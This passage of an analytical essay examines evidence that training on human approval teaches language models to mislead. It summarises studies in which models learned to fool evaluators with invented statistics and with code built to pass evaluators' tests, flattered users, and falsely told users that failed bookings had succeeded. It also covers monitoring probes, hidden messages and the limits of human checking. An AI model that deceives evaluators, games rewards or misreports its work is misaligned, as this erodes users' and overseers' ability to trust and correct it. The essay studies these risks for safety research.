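| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs. The false positive rates cover only questions a model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare mistakes on the same questions.

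The 58.5% error rate is particularly bad. About half of the model's answers were correct, so an error rate above 50% means that evaluators accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The error rate in that run also rose by much more than approval did, so evaluators must have rejected more correct answers and accepted more wrong ones.

Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible or lazy ones don't explain the pattern. The share was 71% and 76% in the two question-answering runs and 90% in programming, where there were only ten students. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

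### What the models learned to do

Before reinforcement learning, the question-answering model often argued badly for its wrong answers, sometimes defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. After training, it argued consistently for one answer, and its causal mistakes were harder to spot. Both versions made up evidence, but the earlier version's was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The trained version supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

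The programming model changed in a different way. Before training, its wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one case, only the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried, even though it passed just 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier model's program passed 58.3%. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

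The model's code also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on their own tests, which the model had in effect learned to pass. The evaluator in the earlier example preferred readable code, but this reward didn't depend on readability, so it didn't discourage confusing code.

Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which they rewarded the same models for choosing the correct answer or passing every test. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed rewards. When the models answered questions, their arguments stayed unconvincing because only the answer earned a reward, and evaluators often said they were unsure. When they wrote programs, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better. The difference came from what the researchers rewarded,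 so reinforcement learning didn't have to make the models misleading.

Finally, Wen and colleagues tested whether a probe could catch the misleading outputs. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Earlier researchers had used one on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Given one flawed program and one sound one, that probe ranked them correctly 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues adapted the method to their own programming model, but even with the best settings they could find, it did little better than guessing.

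They conclude that detectors that work on deliberately planted faults may not work on faults that arise by accident. Alternatively, the probe may have failed because a 7-billion-parameter model doesn't represent the fact that its program is wrong. In that case, the program misleads people without the model having any hidden knowledge of the error. A more capable model that could tell right programs from wrong ones might be easier to probe, but this experiment can't settle that.

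### How much of the result came from the set-up?

The evaluators were near their limits before reinforcement learning began. Few people can read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, and the evaluators' error rate was already above 40%, when guessing would give about 50%. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of evaluators who can't reliably judge the output, but weak evidence about people who have several hours. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't vary their evaluators' ability.

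The programming reward is even further from training on approval, since it contained no human ratings. The researchers used two simple tests because their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward imitated the evaluators fairly well. Its correlation with their verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between the verdicts of two evaluators. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the verdicts, so two easy tests predicted them better than correctness did. But a model trained to pass easy tests will naturally do well with evaluators who check programs by writing easy tests. The result confirms that this weakness carries over to real people, but it doesn't show how strongly a reward model fitted to their ratings would have encouraged a model to exploit it.

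The most serious criticism is about the reading questions. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain a significant part of the findings. While rerunning the experiment, which they had planned to build on, they noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

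Chandna and colleagues traced this to missing information. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens before giving it to the model, and GPT-4o, when asked to check, judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to settle the question. The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the passage. The model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward models could not recognise it, so making the argument sound better was almost the only way to raise the score.

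They then repeated the run with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They had to switch to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and they also had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with around 50% throughout the original run. When they kept Llama 3.1 but removed the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

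Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long text. This is a fair defence of limiting what the reward model sees, since it stands in for an evaluator who can't judge the answer. It's a weaker defence of cutting the passage for the model being trained, because a model that can't find the correct answer can't choose to be right instead of convincing.

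The corrected run doesn't refute the argument either, because the judge also had the passage, and nobody disputes that RLHF can work when the judge has the necessary information. The informative experiment would give the full passage to the model but not to the judge, and neither group reports one.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three runs and didn't repeat the human study. People did find the original trained models' mistakes more convincing. For programming, Chandna and colleagues made only exploratory checks. They found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They still consider the risk plausible, especially for future models, but think the reported effects are probably much too large.

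The study shows that optimising a reward that can't detect mistakes can produce mistakes that fool people. It is still unclear how often ordinary RLHF does this.

### Flattery as a shared mistake

Sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, is easier to observe outside the laboratory. The standard early study, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023), examined preference data that the AI company Anthropic had collected for training. It found that evaluators were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, according to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). Optimising against reward models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. Because the evaluators shared a bias towards agreement, more comparisons wouldn't have averaged out the error.

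Later researchers found related behaviour elsewhere. According to the same summary, Chen and colleagues (2025) got models to comply with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they were given.

None of this shows that RLHF is the only cause. The internet text that models first learn from contains plenty of flattery and agreement. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes it as somewhat unclear how much sycophancy comes from reinforcement learning and how much was already there.

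### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

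OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. That fits the fifth premise of the argument, because another part of training had been cancelling the evaluators' mistake until OpenAI accidentally weakened it.

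OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. As Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019, such approval is weak evidence when the same kind of approval shaped the model. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and decided to trust the users' response.

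OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment and hasn't isolated the effect of the thumbs-up signal. The update also included memory changes and newer data. The model's standing instructions may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the instructions from before and after the reversal and found differences that could explain the flattery.

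People were able to judge these outputs, whereas a difficult program might be beyond them. Testers sensed the problem before release, and by the end of the first weekend OpenAI could see that the behaviour was wrong. But people rating one pleasant reply at a time failed to notice it. In its first statement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback. The case shows that people can approve of poor answers even on tasks they can judge, if developers collect the approval too quickly or from someone who enjoys the mistake.

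### Training against users who can be manipulated

Williams and colleagues studied the same kind of feedback under controlled conditions. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with existing safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, whom other language models played. In each round the model held conversations, the simulated users rated them, and a training algorithm made the well-rated replies more likely. The conversations covered four kinds of situation:

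- A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and rates it well for encouragement.
- A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see.
- A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as trying a cigarette.
- A user asks a political question that gives away their own opinion.

The model behaved well at first in almost all of these situations. Within a few rounds, it was encouraging drug use, agreeing with extreme political views and leaving out the drawbacks of harmful choices. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded, much like the agent in Lang and colleagues' example that hid its installation errors.

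In another version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions, even when the descriptions didn't call them gullible. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice, so its average behaviour across all users would have looked fine.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so their experiment can't show how many real people would do the same. It supports the premise that training teaches a model to exploit such users if they exist, even when the starting model rarely shows the behaviour and has safety training against it. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

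A chatbot usually has some information about the user who will rate it, but none about the paid contractor who will later judge its output. It can't adapt to one contractor's weaknesses, so only mistakes that many contractors share will affect training. Carroll worked on both this experiment and the critique of Wen and colleagues, and the critique relies on this distinction between users and contractors. It accepts that training on user ratings has caused misleading behaviour in practice, but finds much less evidence of this with contractors.

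### What does persuasive ability show?

The models in these experiments are small and old, and current ones can argue far better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations in total, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of a control group who chatted about something non-political.

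The AI systems moved opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did, and by 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament with over a thousand entrants. They also beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. Another eight hours of coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, narrowed the gap but did not close it. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much in real donations as professional fundraisers did.

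The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from writing more text in less time. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better or worse than the coached debaters. Knowing more about the issue beforehand reduced the AI's advantage only modestly, from 7.0 points to 5.4.

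This strengthens the argument's premise that models can produce convincing outputs. But it doesn't show that training on approval gave them this ability or makes them use it. The researchers told the models to persuade people by supplying information, and didn't compare models before and after RLHF. They also measured changes of opinion on policy questions, which have no answer key, so someone who changed their mind after hearing many facts may have been misled or may have learned something.

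The result makes the time limits in Wen and colleagues' study look less artificial. A model can produce claims much faster than any evaluator can check them, so longer answers could overwhelm people who would judge each claim correctly on its own. If wrong answers persuade people this way, limiting answer length might help, although nobody tested this with correct and incorrect answers in these experiments.

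### What has reduced these faults?

Developers can quickly reverse some harmful effects of training on approval once they notice them. OpenAI removed much of the harm in GPT-4o by changing the model's instructions, before it restored the old version. It then promised to block releases over behavioural problems, add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to expert testers' doubts. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to the core training. These commitments address the mistakes that OpenAI described, but neither of its two posts measured their effect.

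The clearest measured gains in the experiments came from giving the source of the reward better information. When Chandna and colleagues let the model and its judge read the passage, training raised accuracy by 23 points. Wen and colleagues' models improved when the reward reflected true correctness. RLHF works when the reward is based on a reliable way to identify right answers. Both remedies restore that condition through a judge that can recognise a right answer or through an answer key, so they don't help where neither is available.

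Remedies that leave the flawed ratings in place worked less well. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up to 75% of the data. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming success and instead began talking users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

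The results also suggest caution about measurements of progress. Models trained to manipulate people often scored about the same as before on public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the difference disappeared completely. Adding the safety examples improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations largely intact. AI judges could recognise blatant cases in conversations like those used in training, but they often missed subtler ones, such as nudging someone away from a booking. A lower sycophancy score therefore means that the model does better on the tested conversations, which may not include the ones where flattery earned the most reward.

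## Where do AI outputs already exceed what people can check?

Wen and colleagues' evaluators worked under tight time limits, but in the autumn of 2026 specialists who had weeks to study some AI-written mathematical proofs still didn't fully understand them. AI companies' models were also producing more code than staff were reading. People can still judge many individual outputs in both fields, so the argument's condition, that outputs exceed what evaluators can judge, holds for only some tasks.

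### More proofs than mathematicians can read

In February 2026 OpenAI tried its models on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems written by leading mathematicians. It noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct without expert review. After hearing from experts, it thought at least five of its attempts were probably right. It had also been confident about another attempt that turned out to be wrong, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Specialists in the field could still correct the company's misjudgment.

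On 6 October OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts, most of them generated by an unreleased model. They form 372 families, which can each include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

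Some of the results have proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. When OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August, it formalised the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. Only about 42% of the main results in the much larger October release had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

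The first errors emerged within a day. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some of their proofs.

Accounts differ on who found the problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit. If outside mathematicians found the sign error, they can still catch serious mistakes in this work quickly. An internal audit would be weaker evidence that people can check the work, since OpenAI may have used AI to run it.

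OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 manuscripts, or about 0.4%, but the true error rate could be much higher because specialists haven't read most of them closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and considered only seven notable, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Just one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician found it overwhelming to go through even the abstracts, which fill about 40 pages.

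Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. The model's attempts at them would help show how often it writes a convincing proof that is wrong. The published manuscripts can't show this because they are a selection of the apparent successes.

### Proofs that a computer accepts and people don't understand

One of the October manuscripts contains a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is intractable to approximate the answer even slightly better than known methods do. The proof has a Lean certificate, but the day after the release Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently no human yet understood it, or almost any of the other proofs.

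His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for much of her career. On first reading, she found the paper so badly written that she couldn't follow it without AI help. The claims she needed were scattered throughout the text, so she had to ask OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put them together. She also found many of the citations irrelevant.

A senior colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee had similar trouble reading a paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin", she recounts in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

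Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted wrong answers too readily, but these mathematicians were more inclined to reject papers they couldn't follow, some of which may well be correct. They still failed to separate correct papers from incorrect ones, but training on the mathematicians' verdicts would probably encourage clearer writing before subtler mistakes. The October release therefore shows that expert judgement has limits, but is little evidence that these proofs fool experts.

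Lean can verify a proof that nobody understands, but people still have to check that the statement in the code matches the original conjecture and that the code adds no extra assumptions. Otherwise, the proof doesn't establish the conjecture.

OpenAI's work on Yang-Mills theory shows how this division of labour can operate. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems asks for a proof that it exists as a rigorous mathematical object and has a property called a mass gap. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof of existence, including a written version of 1,147 pages. A committee of five physicists said on 10 November that it was satisfied, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The committee had checked that the formalisation, about a million lines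 of Lean code, corresponded to the problem. Its members said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

Even this narrower task left room for disagreement. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit pointed out that the official description of the prize problem doesn't accept a weak form of existence unless the solver also proves further properties. He argues that OpenAI proved only the weak form. After the committee released the written proof, he added in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that its assessments of this material mainly check whether the Lean code agrees with the claims in ordinary language. His objection concerns what the theorem means, which experts can debate without following all 1,147 pages of the proof or finding a mistake in them.

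The written proof may also differ from the one that the computer checked. In September, OpenAI released a Lean-verified solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. In that case, the Lean check gives good reason to believe the theorem but much less reason to trust the written proof.

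By late November, explanations still lagged behind answers. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, said he didn't know whether anyone understood an October proof that bears directly on his research, according to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had by then announced an AI-assisted Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Vedomosti reports that the proof was still being assessed, though some Lean specialists were fully confident in it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, says researchers had already verified it.

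### Code that people could read but don't

In software, the main difficulty is volume. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. In leading open-source AI projects, they found that code output had risen while human reviewers were leaving fewer comments per line. Code from automated accounts received far fewer still. Comment counts are only a rough measure of attention, because people can read code without commenting and cleaner code may need fewer comments. Open-source projects may also differ from the companies' private work.

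Two OpenAI researchers have also described staff reading less of the code that models write. Daniel Selsam said that he barely looks at raw code any more and that his colleagues are losing both the ability and the will to take ownership of model-driven research. The other, who posts as roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first one produced. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These remarks can't establish how common this is, but Anthropic also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude.

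Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. That seems plausible for code. In mathematics, both problems have appeared at the same time, because the October release was too large to read quickly and contained many papers that specialists struggled with even one at a time.

Heavy use of AI might also make evaluators worse at checking its outputs. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who found that developers learning a new programming library with AI help ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging. If this effect persists and extends to experienced developers, human ability could decline rather than stay flat as it does in Leike's sketch.

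To remedy this, they propose a comprehension audit, which tests whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the team about it in a meeting like a thesis defence. The team can use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. For every important aspect, at least one person must understand the design, code and process in depth, and someone must be familiar with the results. Nobody has to explain the model's internal workings beyond what the industry already understands. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem.

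Auditors wouldn't need to examine everything. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, checking 17 at random gives a more than 99% chance of catching at least one failure ($1 - 0.75^{17}$). If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Sampling can reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but it could easily miss the most important contribution.

A team could also pass the audit and be wrong. The evaluator who chose the program with the negative-number bug might have explained most of its design well. Conversely, the physicists on the Yang-Mills committee would presumably fail an audit of the written proof, even though they had good reason to accept the formal one. Bodkin and colleagues have only proposed the audits, so there is no evidence yet about how many teams would pass.

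### What would more time or better experts fix?

The cases differ in how much extra time or expertise would help:

| Case | Main difficulty | Effect of more time or better experts |
|---|---|---|
| First Proof attempts | Knowledge | Specialists could judge them, and corrected OpenAI |
| October manuscripts without Lean proofs | Volume | More specialist time would help, but there are hundreds to read |
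| Unique Games and Yang-Mills proofs | Time and unclear writing, possibly new concepts | Probably helpful, but nobody knows how long it would take |
| AI-written code at AI companies | Volume | More reviewing time would help; greater expertise alone would help less |

It is hard to tell whether any of these proofs contain ideas that people can't grasp. Moshkovitz described the central construction in the Unique Games proof as completely new and bizarre, which might suggest that it does. But she also complained about the writing, and a clearer paper might remove much of the difficulty. The Yang-Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s, so the proof sounds long and laborious but not beyond human concepts.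 A few weeks is too short to conclude that specialists will never understand either proof.

Even a temporary failure to check an output can matter for training, because developers need verdicts while they are training a model. A mathematician who understands a proof two years later can't help with the version they are training now. Developers could wait, use only outputs that people can judge in time, or have a proof checker supply the reward.

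### Can researchers still read their models' outputs?

In January 2026 Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote of current models in *Alignment is not solved* that "We can still read and understand their outputs". He called this alignment "on easy mode", because researchers rely on that understanding to create training data, read records of what models did and evaluate progress. Once people can't understand what models do on many tasks, he expects that many current methods will no longer work in the same way.

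Leike's statement is now out of date as a general description of AI outputs. The October proofs came from OpenAI's model rather than Anthropic's, but specialists still could not understand some of them weeks after publication. The evidence is less clear for code, because a researcher who has stopped reading code might still understand it if they tried. None of this shows that alignment researchers can no longer understand the records and training data that Leike was mainly concerned with.

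But even in January, Leike reported that Claude was doing most of the reading of those records. Researchers' picture of how models behaved therefore already depended partly on a model's judgement, though the records were still comprehensible enough for people to check a sample of Claude's readings. Leike also said that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although helping evaluators with them had been its research focus for much of 2025. A mathematician who can't follow a proof may be able to rely on a Lean certificate, but nothing comparable exists for deciding whether a long record shows a model behaving well.

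## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

People often judge work they couldn't do themselves. If checking work is generally easier than producing it, evaluators could keep supervising AI systems well after the systems became better than them at the work. Leike made this case in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), a defence of OpenAI's alignment approach at the time. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks checking is easier for far fewer tasks than supporters of this argument assume.

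### Leike's examples

The clearest examples are formal problems. In the satisfiability problem, the task is to find true-or-false values for a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. Anyone can check a proposed set of values by substituting them into the formula. Finding values that work is much harder. A formula with 100 variables has $2^{100}$ possible sets of values, or about $10^{30}$, and no known method avoids an enormous search in the worst cases.

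P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time. Satisfiability is in NP, and if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time method solves it.

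Leike also gives everyday examples in which checking is easier than producing. People wouldn't watch a sport if most of them couldn't tell who was ahead, and there would be little point in holding a contest if the best players couldn't set themselves apart. Shoppers can compare two smartphones, even on vague qualities such as how nice they are to hold, without knowing how to build one. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. If those assessments were worthless, he argues, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

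Leike cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while its four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it in total. The committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. For papers rated highly enough for a talk or spotlight, he puts their agreement at 94%. By comparison, OpenAI's own evaluators agreed with one another about 70–80% of the time when they compared model outputs.

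The 77% agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time ($0.25^2 + 0.75^2$), mostly by rejecting the same papers. At that acceptance rate, 77% agreement would mean that each committee rejected 46% of the papers the other accepted. So the reviews carry information, but also a lot of noise. Leike limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and leaves open whether such papers advance human knowledge.

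Leike also lists exceptions. It's easier to sign your name than to tell whether a signature is genuine. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but without the key it's very hard to tell whether a block of data contains one. Shoppers struggle to judge nutritional supplements because only expensive laboratory equipment can show what is in them. Leike notes that low-quality goods often flood markets like this.

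Two of Leike's caveats matter more for AI. The first concerns work designed to get past the check. A malicious AI system could plant a hidden weakness in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would read the training code and miss it. The second concerns code too dangerous to run. Programmers learn a lot about a program by running it. Leike thinks that if they can't, rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a flaw someone has hidden in it.

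### Four claims that sound alike

"Checking is easier than producing" can mean at least four things, and Leike's examples don't support them equally:

| Claim | Examples for it | Examples against it |
|---|---|---|
| Some reliable checker exists | Satisfiability, proofs in Lean, final scores in sport | Flaws hidden in arbitrary code |
| Checking typical work is cheaper than producing it | Peer review, staff appraisals, smartphones | Signatures, nutritional supplements |
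| Checking work selected to pass the check is cheaper than producing it | Satisfiability, proofs in Lean | Weaknesses hidden in a model's training |
| A less capable evaluator can check a more capable producer | Satisfiability, spectators at a match | Shoppers choosing supplements |

Satisfiability supports all four because nobody can fool the check. A proposed set of values either satisfies the formula or doesn't, however clever or malicious its author. Lean offers nearly the same protection for proofs, once people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended claim.

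Peer review supports much less. Reviewers are usually about as skilled as the authors, so peer review gives no evidence about less capable evaluators. Most authors are also trying to be right, although they write to please reviewers too, and Leike concedes that academics over-optimise measures such as citation counts.

Spectators do judge players who are far better than they are, but the rules of the game settle who has won. Spectators judge less well when there is no score to go by. For example, someone who judges a chess position by counting the pieces will misread a brilliant sacrifice.

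RLHF can keep working on tasks that evaluators couldn't do themselves only if those evaluators can check the work of a more capable producer, even after training has selected outputs for their approval. Leike's everyday examples provide little evidence that they can. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment comes closer to testing this, at least on selection, and its student evaluators accepted more wrong programs after the model was trained than before.

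### The program that halts

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), Wentworth argues that the comparison with P and NP is circular. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking those solutions is easier than producing them.

His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops. But no algorithm can check, for every program, whether it halts.

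Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on RLHF, replied in the comments that most people's intuitions come from everyday delegation, not complexity theory. People review papers more easily than they write them, and often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He compared the halting example to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can make a 12-inch pile, but deciding whether a pile of 6.0000001 inches qualifies would take very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". Whoever asked for the sand can avoid the problem by asking for a taller pile, and someone who asked for a program that halts can likewise send back a baffling one.

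Other commenters pointed out that an evaluator can ask for evidence along with the answer. One suggested semiprimes, numbers that are the product of two primes, as a better example than halting programs. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising the result as a semiprime from the number alone is very hard. But if the producer also supplies the two primes, the evaluator only has to multiply them and run a quick test that each is prime.

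This helps only if evaluators can check the supporting evidence. Wen and colleagues' question-answering model persuaded people with invented evidence. Evaluators who send back whatever is hard to follow may also reject correct answers. They would have rejected the October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which has passed a computer check.

Wentworth answered that checking is hard mainly when there is an adversary, because the evaluator then has to handle every possible input. The producer can look for borderline cases that fool both the person and the test, so asking it to try again may not help. He thinks reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing a problem meant a death sentence, he argued, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that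 rule either. He said that for fraud, a "meaningful probability of being caught" is enough to make delegation to AI work.

Which of them is right depends on how much harm one miss would do. A meaningful chance of detection can be enough to make training favour correct answers, as in the worked example about convincing wrong answers, but it isn't enough if a single undetected act of sabotage would be disastrous, which is the kind of case Wentworth has in mind.

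The two also disagreed about flaws that someone else has found. Christiano accepts that checking arbitrary software for security holes is much harder than writing secure software. But he thinks a correct claim about a particular hole is usually easy to confirm, so AI systems could help by finding the holes. Leike makes the same point about bugs. Another commenter asked how this would show that the code was safe, since confirming one flaw is much easier than confirming that none remain. Someone else gave the example of a plan that might contain a hidden message. Revealing the message proves it exists, but there may be no comparably short proof that a clean plan has no hidden message.

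Wentworth argued that people would mostly miss flaws that are hard to confirm, so the fact that they rarely see any proves little. Christiano proposed looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to recognise, in fields such as software where a successful attack eventually proves a flaw exists. He had looked at some entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This is only modest evidence because humans devised the tricks, but his proposal would test the disagreement much better than exchanging analogies.

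### Flaws that nobody thinks to check

Two years later, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth made an argument based on ignorance rather than adversaries. He writes that if he researched any object in his house in depth, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. In the comments, he gives the example of a desk and screen that put his neck at an awkward angle. He adjusts without thinking, and when his neck hurts later, the cause isn't obvious. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects similar results when people delegate alignment research to AI, because they won't know what to pay attention to.

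Wentworth presents this as his main disagreement with Christiano, and guesses that Christiano believes checking is generally easy. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who shares much of Christiano's view, objected that Wentworth was arguing against a different claim from Shah's own, which is that checking is easier than producing. That can be true even when checking is hard. Flaws that refrigerator buyers miss don't matter much to Shah unless building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter said that Wentworth hadn't described Christiano's views accurately at all. According to a further comment, Christiano had by then withdrawn from public discussion of AI safety because of his work for the US government.

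Shah's distinction is right, and it matters for anyone deciding whether to delegate a job or do it themselves. Training, however, requires evaluators to judge answers reliably, and they can fail to do so even if checking an answer takes a hundredth of the effort of producing it.

The household evidence is weak on both sides. Wentworth hasn't published a survey of his belongings, and he agrees that testing the claim properly would take a lot of resources. One commenter reports the opposite experience, saying that research into popular products mostly turns up clever design decisions they hadn't appreciated. The commenter adds that enough effort will find room for improvement in anything, so the useful question is how much effort it takes and how much a buyer can spare.

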